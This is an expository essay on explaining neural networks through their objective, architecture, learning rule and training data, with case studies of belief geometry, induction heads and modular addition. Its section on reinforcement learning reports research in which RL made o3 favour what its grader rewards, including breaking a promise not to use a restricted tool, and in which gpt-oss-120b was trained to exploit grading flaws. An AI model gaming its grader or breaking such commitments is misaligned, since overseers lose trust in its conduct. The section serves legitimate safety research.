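An account of the curve that represents a character count, and of the attention heads that build it, describes Claude 3.5 Haiku after training. Some researchers think it is more promising to explain a network by how it learned. In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists organise their work around three components: the objective that learning improves, the architecture that signals travel through, and the learning rule that changes the connections. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argued that these components may be far easier to understand than the network they produce.

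For a language model in its main phase of training, all three are simple to state. The objective is to make $-\log p$ small, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The architecture is the stack of attention layers and MLPs. The learning rule is usually a version of the Adam algorithm.

### Short recipes and long results

Programmers can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can compress those weights into something a person could follow. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, where any small set leaves out a lot that would improve play, so a network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity. A network with knowledge of balloons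 likewise has to store that they are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, because no short formula generates such facts.

They extend the argument to brains. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules by which a brain develops may be compact even if what a person has learned is not. They also reject the comparison with gases that Zou later used to support representation engineering. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may still carry effects from early in the animal's life.

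This objection applies to population explanations as much as to circuit explanations, but only where the world itself is hard to summarise. Breaking lines at a fixed width, for example, is a simple task, and Gurnee and colleagues found a fairly simple mechanism for it. Lillicrap and Kording also wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of 2019 would say those methods gave a good understanding of GPT-2. Researchers have since explained several of its behaviours, though not the model as a whole.

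Neuroscientists have to infer all three components. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises many objectives, which vary between regions and over development. Matching artificial networks to brain recordings may not reveal which objectives the brain optimises. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. It also counts the training data as a fourth component.

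A language model's developers know its objective, architecture, learning rule and training data. Outsiders often don't know the data, because most companies don't publish it for their strongest models. Pythia and OLMo are exceptions, with public data and checkpoints from throughout training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, repeat and alter the training history of models like these, which nobody can do for a brain.

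But someone can know a network's objective, architecture and learning rule without understanding the trained network, as Gao and Ganguli pointed out in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015). A fairer test of the three-part proposal is whether knowing all three lets someone predict what researchers will find inside the network.

### Predicting the shape of activations from the data

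Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made a prediction of this kind. They generated training data from processes with a few hidden states. Each process emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, the observer needs a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token $x$ it becomes

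$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} .$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a process has two states. In state 1 it emits "a" 90% of the time and "b" otherwise, and in state 2 it does the reverse. After each token it switches state with probability 20%. For the token "a", this gives

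$$T^{(a)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \times 0.8 & 0.9 \times 0.2 \\ 0.1 \times 0.2 & 0.1 \times 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.18 \\ 0.02 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An observer who starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees "a" gets (0.37, 0.13), which sums to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives the new belief, (0.74, 0.26). Repeating the calculation for a second token gives these results:

| Tokens so far | Probability of state 1 |
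|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| a | 0.74 |
| aa | 0.78 |
| ba | 0.66 |
| ab | 0.34 |
| bb | 0.22 |

However long the text gets, the probability after an "a" stays between 0.63 and 0.78. It falls between 0.63 and 0.70 or between 0.76 and 0.78, depending on the token before the "a". Each earlier token splits these bands again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal along a line. If a transformer trained on this process represents beliefs linearly, its activations should form the same pattern along some direction.

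Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs about the current state, given the sequence so far, form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to map the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream onto these beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre. The pattern emerged gradually during training.

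The Mess3 result is less surprising than the picture suggests, because for this process the belief can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. Any transformer that predicts the tokens well must therefore contain much the same geometry near its output.

Another of their processes is a better test. It emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the model kept information that wasn't needed to predict the next token.

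A simpler process, which repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit, shows why it would. After seeing only "10", an observer can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. After "01", the next token is the random bit. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely. But if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An observer who had kept only the next-token probabilities couldn't tell which would follow.

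For the exclusive-or process, the regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on all the layers together. Shai and colleagues had expected beliefs with identical next-token predictions to become hard to tell apart before the output, but the theory doesn't predict where in the network the information should be. Their processes also had at most five hidden states, and nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary language.

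The equation also does not describe the transformer's mechanism. According to Shai and colleagues, later work found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which can update a belief one token at a time. A transformer has too few layers to do this on a long text, so it has to combine evidence from many tokens in parallel. Shai and colleagues did not look for the circuit that does this. The objective and the data predicted the population geometry that both architectures share, but not how each one computes it.

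### When and why induction heads form

Induction heads are the best example of a circuit that researchers can partly explain by its training. Text repeats names and phrases, so a model that can copy them has a lower loss. The architecture explains why this takes two attention layers. A previous-token head in one layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, and an induction head in a later layer attends to positions where that preceding token matches the current one.

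In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a short period early in training, when models also abruptly become better at using earlier text. They then changed the architecture so that a head's keys could mix information from the current token and the one before, which removes the need for a previous-token head. Models with a single attention layer now showed the same abrupt improvement, and larger models showed it earlier. This is strong evidence for the architectural part of the explanation, because changing the architecture changed the outcome as expected.

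Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed previous-token heads through the training of four sizes of Pythia, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has nine versions with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights. Trott measured the share of attention that each head gave to the preceding token in ten English stories. In all four sizes, the highest share rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance. In larger models, the rise started earlier, was faster and reached a higher peak.

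The consistency suggests that previous-token heads result more from the recipe than from chance. But Trott measured the 2 billion token figure rather than deriving it from the recipe. Trott also acknowledges that an attention pattern doesn't prove what a head does for the model.

### One task, two algorithms

Two networks can learn the same task perfectly but compute the answer differently. The usual example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 7 + 8 = 3. Small transformers learn to place the numbers around circles, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that they can then find the answer in at least two ways.

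On a circle with 12 numbers, 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 450°, which is the same position as 90°, where 3 sits. To add the angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other.

The "pizza" algorithm only averages the two positions. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225°, and doubling that also gives 90° (450° minus a full turn). The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies on the opposite side of the circle, at 45°, and doubling it gives 90° as well. But the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction, so the algorithm is unreliable for numbers on opposite sides and needs further circles with different spacings.

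Transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while transformers whose attention had to weight both numbers equally learned the pizza algorithm. Both kinds of network had the same objective and arranged the numbers on a circle, so a researcher who knew only those two facts could not have said which algorithm a network used. Knowing the architecture would have helped, but only after someone had examined the internals of both kinds of network.

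The objective and the architecture together do not always determine a network's mechanism. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The linear representation in their own models must therefore be due to how those models learned.

A network's mechanism can also change while its objective, architecture and learning rule stay the same. In grokking, for example, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later abruptly starts to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the network usually becomes simpler inside during this change. Its accuracy on the training examples may already have been perfect before the change.

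### What recurs from one training run to the next

Whether two models have "the same" circuit depends on what has to match. Trott distinguishes five kinds of match, partly by analogy with neurophysiology, where similar rhythms can come from quite different cells.

| What has to match | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Function: some head does the job | Induction heads appear in models of many sizes |
| Development: it appears at the same point in training | Very consistent for previous-token heads |
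| Position: it sits at a similar depth | Fairly consistent for induction heads, less so for previous-token heads |
| Relations: it works with the same kinds of component | Induction heads depend on previous-token heads |
| Configuration: it occupies a similar region of weight space or activation space | Trott's experiment does not address this |

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job in two models. A circuit explanation in terms of roles and relations can carry over to a new model, but researchers usually have to find the heads again. Trott also cites research in which several circuits, including one for subject–verb agreement, developed similarly in Pythia models of different sizes. These circuits perform simple, useful functions closely tied to predicting tokens, where one would expect the most similarity between models.

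Training can also produce very different behaviour from the same starting point. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had the small model Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as the reward. All sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but half used one wording of the rating request and half used another. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one kind sounded like a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a reward without criteria constrains a model very little, but the results show how much behaviour can depend on chance when the objective allows many outcomes.

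### What reinforcement learning selects

After learning to predict text, most language models go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can't see why the model gave an answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Similarly, a language model might learn to do the task as intended or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

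To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops; for the other, they implied the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions. If the first does so in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

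They applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool it needed for its task. At the late checkpoint, whether it kept the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

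The team checked the method on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. Three models, each trained to please a particular party, favoured that party on short programming tasks.

This result shows that RL made o3's choices depend more on beliefs about the grader, which neither a circuit nor a geometry had shown. It doesn't identify which heads or directions carry those beliefs, and it may not hold for RL in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training is well documented, so researchers could look for the cause of the difference by varying one part of it at a time.

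Other researchers try to calculate why a trait spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to track traits that become more common although the reward never targets them. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, $w$ is an answer's reward and bars mean averages. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, and that these earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.6, perhaps because careful answers tend to have lists. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward 0.7. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share with lists would rise by about 7 points in one round, although the grader never looked for lists.

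In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They hope developers can use it to find what causes a bad trait and change that part of training.

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one environment gains strength only there, whereas reasoning about the grader can gain strength in every environment if the learning transfers, and the conclusion depends on that transfer. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve a reward-seeker's skill at it, which the paper's author calls unrealistic.

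### Why a mechanism arose and how it works

The three-part framework explains why training produces a particular mechanism or tendency, while circuit and population explanations describe how the trained network works. Someone could know every weight involved in an induction head without knowing why induction heads appear at about the same time in so many models. Knowing that RL pushed o3 towards pleasing its grader, in turn, may not help anyone detect that tendency in its activations. A developer who wants to prevent the tendency needs to know how training produces it, while an auditor who receives a finished model needs to know what is inside it.

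The framework is also neutral between circuits and populations. Shai and colleagues used it to predict a shape in activation space, and Olsson and colleagues used it to predict which architectures would let a copying mechanism form. Both teams therefore knew what to look for, a large advantage that the team studying line breaks lacked at first.

Some researchers want a vocabulary that covers both a network's training and its mechanisms. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models by computations that influence their actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Reward-seeking would be one such pattern. This could connect the two subjects, but researchers would still have to find the computation in the network to know that they had named one pattern and not several.

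Neuroscientists compare the geometry of brain activity with that of artificial networks partly to guess what the brain is optimising. This use of population methods is unnecessary for a language model, because its developers can look up its training objective. They still have to examine its activations and weights to find out which of the mechanisms compatible with that objective it has learned.
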